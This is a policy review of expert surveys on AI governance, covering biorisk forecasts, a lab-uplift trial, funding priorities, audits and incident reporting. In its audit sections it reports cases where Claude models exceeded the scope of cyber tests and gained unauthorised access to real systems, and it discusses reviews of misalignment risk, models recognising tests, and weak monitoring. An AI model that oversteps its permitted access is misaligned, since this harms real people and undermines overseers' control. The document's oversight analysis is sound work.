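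It is harder to tell whether the fall came from asking different experts. Lab staff and other respondents rated audits almost equally in 2023, so having fewer lab employees on the panel would not explain it. But the RAND experts may still have been warier of government than the earlier panels, which would lower the scores for both mandatory audits and mandatory standards. Comparing the two forms of standards cannot rule this out.

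The European respondents were more favourable to binding rules than the RAND panel, and so were the experts in the Delphi study of AI risks that Hung and colleagues drew on. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of that study, lists among its implications the need to back voluntary action by developers with rules and enforcement. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. But they did not compare policies on feasibility, and they could hold these views about risk and still expect Congress to do nothing. The European panel was discussing a region that already had a binding AI law. Neither result shows that its experts would have disagreed with the RAND panel if asked the same questions.

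The lists also differed. The 2023 survey compared audits with 49 other things a lab could do, many of them less popular, while the RAND study compared them with ten other categories of law and policy. A measure can drop in a ranking simply because the alternatives are more popular. This cannot explain the whole difference, since the RAND experts had doubts about most of the categories, regardless of how they ranked.

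A better test would ask one group of experts to rate voluntary and mandatory audits separately for desirability, chance of adoption and how well they would work. If politics is the main obstacle, mandatory audits should score well on everything except adoption. If the experts object to compulsion, mandatory audits should score worse on desirability too. Asking lab employees, academics, rights groups and security specialists the same questions would show how much the results depend on whom researchers ask.

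## Estimates of how much measures lower risk and where extra effort should go

An expert could believe that mandatory audits are desirable, feasible and likely to become law, yet expect them to reduce risk very little. Ratings of agreement don't measure expected risk reduction. In the 2023 survey, someone who thought audits would halve the chance of a catastrophe and someone who thought they would cut it by 1% could both answer "strongly agree", which counted for 2 points.

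To estimate how much a measure lowers risk, an expert has to forecast the risk of the same disaster with and without the measure. A government can then compare the difference with the measure's cost or with the effect of another measure. A funder deciding where to put extra money also needs to know how much others are already doing.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The most specific estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, with and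 without safeguards.

| What the experts assumed | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but both kinds of safeguard are in place | 0.4% |

One kind of safeguard would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other would be laws in major economies requiring companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

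The 0.4% should be compared with 1.25%, because both figures assume that AI has helped non-experts to make influenza. The 1.5% belongs to a different scenario. The implied reduction is

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points,

which is 68% of the risk in that scenario. AI had added 0.95 points to the baseline of 0.3%, so the safeguards would cancel about 89% of the increase. An epidemic of this kind kills at least 100,000 people, so a cut of 0.85 points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. Nobody could work out such a figure from a mean agreement of 1.80.

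The estimate covers both kinds of safeguard together, so it does not show how much either would achieve alone. The assumption about private weights is also hard to meet, since one sufficiently capable model with public weights could undo it. The figures are group medians, so it is possible that no expert expected a fall of 0.85 points.

The experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most thought no model would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

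### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigation

The MIT-led Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covered far more risks in much less detail. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts answered up to three rounds of questions. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 risks over the next five years, first under "business as usual" and then with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to deal with the risk.

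Pragmatic mitigations cut the number of risks with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10% from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and the centralisation of power (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
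| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

These percentages cannot be used to rank governance measures, because the researchers did not ask which measures work. They deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured better chatbot filters, and another a licensing system with inspectors. The study shows that experts expect moderate efforts of some kind to help a good deal, but it gives a legislator no reason to choose audits over incident reporting.

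The differences between risks are also hard to interpret. Risks that started higher had more room to fall, which may be why some of them fell the most. But competition fell further than the centralisation of power, which started higher. Experts may consider competition easier to manage, or the difference may reflect who answered, since experts rated only the risks they knew about and between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

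The biosecurity experts' annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over five years, far below the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions. The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe is much broader than extreme risk. It includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. A single very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

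The researchers also averaged the experts' probabilities, whereas the biorisk figures are medians. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The researchers point out that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. So I would put more weight on the direction of the change than on whether a risk ends up just above or below 10%.

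### Checking forecasts against a laboratory trial

Even after 2028, it will be hard to tell how accurate the epidemic forecasts were. An annual risk of 1.25% would mean no such epidemic in 98.75% of years, compared with 99.7% at a risk of 0.3%, so one year without an epidemic is almost no evidence for either figure. It would take more than 300 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

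It is much easier to test how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work, one of the things the epidemic forecasts depend on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

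In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, how many people in each study group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
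| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert came between the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. A 27% success rate implied about 21 successes among its 77 members, but only 4 succeeded, a shortfall too large to plausibly be bad luck. The forecast for the other group may have been reasonable. A 12% success rate implied about 9 successes among 76 people, and if that rate were right, 5 or fewer would succeed by chance roughly one time in ten.

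It is less clear how badly the forecasters misjudged the help AI gave. They expected it to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points, and a gain of more than about 7 points is hard to reconcile with the results. But in relative terms, they expected the rate to slightly more than double, and the trial was too small to rule that out, since its 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

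The AI group did better on most of the smaller steps. It completed the cell culture task more often (69% against 55%) and was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored stages. Pooling the evidence across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it is safer to conclude that AI was less useful than forecasters expected than to conclude that it was useless.

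The virologists made the largest errors, mostly by overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% of beginners to manage the tasks with only the internet, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to learn. They expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the success rate, close to the superforecasters' 8.

### How far to trust the risk estimates

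The trial is a reason to distrust experts' sense of what AI lets people do in practice. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on the troubleshooting test. They then greatly overestimated how much models that had already matched virologists would help beginners in the trial. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the risk estimates can't be corrected just by lowering them all.

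The trial did not test the safeguards, so their estimated effect, a fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, is still an untested judgement. The models ran without safety classifiers and the researchers supplied the materials, so no participant had to get past a model's safeguards or a DNA company's checks.

A forecast from Parry and colleagues gives the 1.25% some support. They asked their forecasters to imagine a later trial in which half the participants completed the core tasks. The median forecaster then put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1.3%. The two questions differed because the trial's virus was easier to make than influenza, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, and because the second survey also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But the similar answers suggest that specialists roughly agree on how dangerous widespread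 laboratory skill would be, although they have been much worse at judging how close the world is to it.

The 1.5% estimate looks weaker. Its condition was met in April 2025, when o3 matched the virologists. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel at least four months later, the median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. The two panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about the test. Others may have decided that passing it meant less than the first panel had assumed.

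Learning the trial's results changed the forecasts only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change may be reasonable, since beginners are only one possible source of an outbreak. Forecasters also disagreed widely in the first survey. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. Whether a policy seems worth its cost could depend on which of these estimates is used.

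The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best available. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held the participants back, a repeat of the trial with newer models could find a larger effect. Parry's forecasters, who had seen the first result, did not expect a much larger one. They predicted a success rate of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

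In a personal post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the trial proposes repeating such studies about twice a year. The researcher warns that nobody yet knows whether these studies overstate or understate how much AI would help people in the real world. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and practised users might get more out of the same models.

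### Where the next researcher or dollar should go

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in reducing existential risk, said where their community should put more resources. Each could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as most needing significantly more. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

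The question was about *additional* resources, so the other 85% may still have thought technical research important. A field can be vital but already have more money and people than others. One respondent said that all the issues were extremely important and that their answers reflected which seemed most neglected. Another wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. That person could support every safeguard in the biorisk study without contradicting themselves.

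The attendees also rated categories of risk from -2 (much less effort) to 2 (much more). The danger of people using AI to seize power scored highest, at 0.78. The danger of AI systems seizing power themselves scored -0.14, although respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on it. These scores are harder to interpret than the choice of three sub-fields, because respondents could ask for more effort on everything.

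One critic argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them memos promoting some of those ideas, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Other commenters listed groups they thought might be missing, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards one outlook but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many guests had probably answered before reading them.

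The criticism is fair about the label "leaders of AI safety", but it matters more here that all the respondents came from the catastrophic-risk community. Their first choice, advocacy, concerns how that community should spend its own time and money. Rights groups and companies have different resources and would have to decide for themselves how to use them.

An earlier survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, used a more formal list. The think tank, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, approached 229 people with knowledge of AI governance in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but broader than a single project. They also described their overall plan for a good outcome and estimated the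 risk of an existential catastrophe.

Rethink Priorities left the highest- and lowest-rated goals out of its public announcement. It put the results in a separate folder and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them. As a result, the survey is less visible in public debate than the 2023 survey of lab practices, although it had twice as many respondents. It is also out of date, because the researchers collected the answers before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue. One of them later said the list might seem to have odd omissions.

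A rougher survey tried to put prices on different kinds of effort. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment or grantmaking to value various goods in terms of one extra technical safety researcher. The 50 usable replies valued that researcher at a median of $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. A typical policy specialist was worth about 0.7 researchers, and an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy was worth about 65 researchers, or

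65 × $125,000 = $8.1 million.

One commenter found it absurd that respondents would treat better policy from the US government as equal to $8.1 million in grants. Another replied that "5%" was so badly defined that the answer depended mostly on how one read it. The blogger recommended treating the results only as a very rough starting point. The results do show why a general statement that "policy deserves more" doesn't help a funder much. These respondents valued better policy highly, but they valued a typical extra policy specialist less than a technical researcher because they thought it would take about 93 such specialists to improve policy by five points.

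The *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security research asked specialists which technical problems, if solved, would most reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. It was designed to guide funding within technical research, so it cannot show whether a grant should go to research or to lobbying.

### Why these lists look different from lists of best practices

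The 2023 survey and the 2026 summit survey both used scales from -2 to 2, but their scores mean different things. In 2023, a score of 0 meant respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed with a practice. At the summit, it meant they on average wanted spending to stay about the same. A well-funded programme that everyone considered essential could score close to 2 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

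The lists also contain different kinds of items. Schuett and colleagues listed company practices such as audits and red teaming, while the summit's list contained fields of work that a donor or job-seeker could choose. Advocacy may be a way to get a company to adopt audits. An expert who believes that labs should commission audits, but that they won't without outside pressure, would give audits 2 points on the first list and choose advocacy on the second.

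The 2023 list covered practices for AI labs, so it could not have included measures such as screening DNA orders, which would be done by DNA manufacturers. This screening is one of the two safeguards that biosecurity experts credited with bringing the risk back almost to its baseline. The 2023 panel did consider whether labs should refrain from open-sourcing powerful models, and this was one of the more contested practices on the list. The biosecurity experts' most favourable forecast, however, assumed that every frontier developer would be required to keep its model weights private.

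## Testing before release and audits by outsiders

Four of the five practices that experts rated highest in 2023 are ways of finding out how dangerous a model is: risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, third-party audits and external red teaming. Rights groups, AI companies and security agencies also call for tests and audits, but often to check for different problems. New York City makes employers commission bias audits of hiring software, while US nuclear weapons specialists have tested a chatbot in secret to see what information it could give about nuclear bombs.

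### How risk assessments and capability tests work

In a risk assessment, a developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, gathers evidence on how likely that is, and judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic defends eight claims in this section, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. It then lists reasons it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, and gives an overall rating of the risk. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own AI model, Claude.

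The developer does the testing and also sets much of the standard. Anthropic compares its models with capability thresholds in its own safety policy. It changed two of these thresholds after its previous risk report, one for automated AI research and one for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be improvements, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the risk has changed or only the threshold.

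Dangerous capability evaluations supply some of the evidence. The testers pick a harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and turn it into tasks that a model can attempt without hurting anyone. They give the model suitable tools, run it many times and compare its results with those of skilled people or with a threshold. They often switch off its safeguards to find out what someone could do with the model after stealing it or bypassing them. Testing the safeguards is a separate job. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

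Outsiders run some of these tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it through an API, which lets testers send a model prompts without seeing its inner workings. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities, so this judgement also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

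The number of attempts matters too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the same model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If the true rate was 9 in 43, the chance that five runs would have shown no such behaviour is

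(34/43)⁵ ≈ 31%.

A cheaper test could easily have missed the problem. The case also shows that testing itself can do harm, and the institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### What an auditor adds

An auditor checks the developer as well as the model. That can mean reading internal records, questioning staff and finding out whether the company follows its own rules. There is no standard procedure, but METR's reviews of Anthropic show how an audit can work. Anthropic writes its argument that the risk is low and gives METR a fuller version than it publishes. METR asks questions, looks for gaps and writes an opinion, and Anthropic checks the draft for confidential information before publication.

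The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic later answered more than two dozen questions when METR (2026) reviewed its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company decides what to do with the findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated AI research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. It then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

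Preparing for an auditor can reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

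### Three kinds of test

The words "test" and "audit" cover work that has very little in common:

| | Bias audit of hiring software | Company red team | Classified nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An independent auditor | Employees or contractors | US government specialists |
| Access | Records of how applicants fared | The model before release | The model, in a secure setting |
| Standard | Gaps in selection rates, with no pass mark | The company's own policy | Secret |
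| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The company, which may publish parts | Mostly officials |
| What follows | The employer may keep using the tool | The company decides | The company can add safeguards |

The bias audit is the simplest of these. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 130 of 1,000 women on to an interview. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one:

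13% / 20% = 0.65.

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law requires only that employers publish the ratio. An auditor can calculate it without examining the model, and it does not measure whether the model can help somebody make a weapon.

Specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude on nuclear weapons in a classified setting because Anthropic's staff could not lawfully know all the facts needed to judge its answers. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test or check its standard. In 2025 the agency and the company announced a filter that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

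### What rights groups ask for

Rights groups mostly want the law to require audits of systems already in use. The Leadership Conference's request for enforceable bias audits is typical. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy organisation, has also called for mandatory impact assessments and independent audits. Both groups belong at the top of the scale of backing, but their support is for audits of discrimination and privacy.

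Some groups want stricter requirements for testing before release than the AI companies do. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of AI, drew lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The institute recommended that regulators and independent evaluators examine the most capable models throughout their development, and that developers need approval to continue at certain points. EPIC, the campaign group Accountable Tech and AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, argued in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) that companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful.

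AI Now is much less keen on audits as the main remedy. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), it warned that they could strengthen the industry's power and draw attention away from larger reforms. For instance, an audit can establish that a face recognition system is equally accurate for everyone, but a rights group may think the police should not use it at all. Critics can also point to New York, where Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found bias audits on the websites of only 18. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

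Rights groups give little support specifically to dangerous capability evaluations. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, all associated with AI Now, argued in a 2024 paper on military AI that the focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use these models. A group could share this complaint about priorities and still want the tests. But a demand for bias audits does not count as support for testing models for weapons capabilities.

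### What the companies have promised

In July 2023, about ten weeks after the expert survey closed, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a voluntary commitment to the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release. The testing would cover biological and cyber risks as well as effects on society. The companies thus publicly accepted the general idea of outside testing, which the experts had endorsed in the survey.

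At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made commitments that were more detailed about risk assessment but less strict about involving outsiders. The companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society and others took part. A company could meet these commitments without involving any outsiders, as long as it said so.

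The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find suitable evaluators. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work.

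Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act itself still requires Meta to evaluate any model with systemic risk. IBM could sign and still object to mandatory audits, because its own models were probably too small for the rules on systemic risk to apply.

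The latest American promise is an accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta signed this one, along with Google, OpenAI and xAI (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

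Most large developers therefore support outside testing as a voluntary practice, and many have accepted a version with legal weight in Europe, where they may have had little choice. The accord could change, since Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering binding regulation.

### Governments as testers

Security officials want to know what a model can do before rivals or criminals find out, and they prefer to do some of the testing themselves. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden told the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, and told the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy to prepare classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it as a testing body, and its 2025 AI Action Plan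 called for evaluations of national security risks. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has published findings from more than 30 advanced systems, according to Qiao and colleagues.

These arrangements were voluntary, which would put the security agencies on the second level of the scale, but the events of June 2026 make that placement harder to defend. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*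 (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. This version would offer little to rights groups that want regulators to be able to stop a model's release. The public does not know what tests a model has to pass, and nothing suggests that the government tests for discrimination or privacy problems.

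### Where the agreement stops

The groups agree that a developer should look for serious dangers in its systems and should not be the only judge of what it finds. Third-party audits are a consensus measure in that limited sense. Industry, the security agencies and the catastrophic-risk community back dangerous capability evaluations, but rights groups have mostly put their effort elsewhere.

The most familiar disagreement is over whether the law should require outside checks. It divides experts as well, as the RAND panel's doubts about mandatory audits show. How much access testers get also matters. A tester with API access can discover that a model can write malicious code, but not whether the company's monitoring would notice if the model did so inside the company. The tester would need access to the company's records and staff to find that out. Companies have reasons to resist giving this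 access, since some of the information would help competitors or criminals.

Independence is also difficult to secure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but an auditor without shares may still want the company to invite it back. Hugging Face's Irene Solaiman also stressed expertise, along with repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

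Groups disagree most about what should happen after a bad test result. Under the White House, Seoul and 2026 commitments, the company decides whether to release the model, even if it has promised to stop at certain limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute would give a regulator that power. The EU comes closer to this than the voluntary schemes, because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. The US government has also got a model withdrawn, though it used a law written for exports.

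In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, worries that the talk of auditing is premature. Agreement on the law would not solve the problem. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

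This is a strong objection to certificates that declare a model safe, but a much weaker one to audits of facts. Even without a settled theory of AI risk, an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it describes, whether it monitored every system and whether it left bad results out of its report. Bias auditors are in a better position because a selection rate is easy to define, although people still disagree about which gaps are unfair.

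### How far practice has come

Companies' published safety commitments remain weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, many based on practices that experts had supported in the 2023 survey. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", so an outsider could not easily tell whether they had kept a commitment.

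The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance. But the researchers also calculated that a company matching the best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The ratings cover documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The Future of Life Institute, which looks at a wider range of company practices, also put Anthropic first in its summer 2025 index, with a C+.

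Outside review has advanced faster than the frameworks. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR (2026) has since argued for regular assessments of whole companies rather than one-off tests at release. A test just before release comes too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

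Even limited access can change what outside reviewers conclude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

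Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced better terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in the company's offices with much the same access as staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still demand that they remove certain sensitive details.

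The November results show how much that exception matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the removals had affected the evidence. Readers can therefore see that METR disagreed with the company, but they cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

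All this concerns one unusually open company and one non-profit. Other companies are due to hire outside auditors soon, but many governments are not ready to check the work. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026. At most nine (fewer than 40%) had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming, system testing and safety audits, while at least ten (more than 40%) had them for independent verification and compliance reviews. At least one country therefore has relatively stable arrangements for checking that developers follow the rules, but not for testing their models.

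## Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and company risk oversight

Tests and audits can miss dangers that appear only once a model is in use. A government then depends on managers to notice the problem, on the company to report it, and on employees to speak up if the company doesn't. California and New York now have laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents, and California's law also protects some employees who raise concerns.

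### How an incident reporting system works

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. Researchers call it a near miss if no harm occurred. For example, a chatbot might give a nurse the wrong dose of a drug, and a pharmacist might catch the mistake before it harms the patient. The developer and other hospitals would still want to know about the error.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined how nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and health care, collect such reports. They identify seven choices that the designer of a system has to make:

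| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from mistakes, or holding someone responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users or victims; a regulator, another public body or the company itself |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger has gone | A flaw, a near miss or actual harm |
| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
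| What follows | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action |

The purpose of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway is more likely to admit it if nobody can use the report as evidence. US pilots can therefore report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. But a regulator that wants to hold a company responsible needs names and the power to demand answers. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both purposes, and suggested that AI may need separate ones.

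The aviation model may not suit AI developers. US railways tried a similar scheme, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

Compulsory reporting usually covers only severe harm, such as deaths. There is some evidence that it changes behaviour. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The definition of a reportable breach mattered too. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

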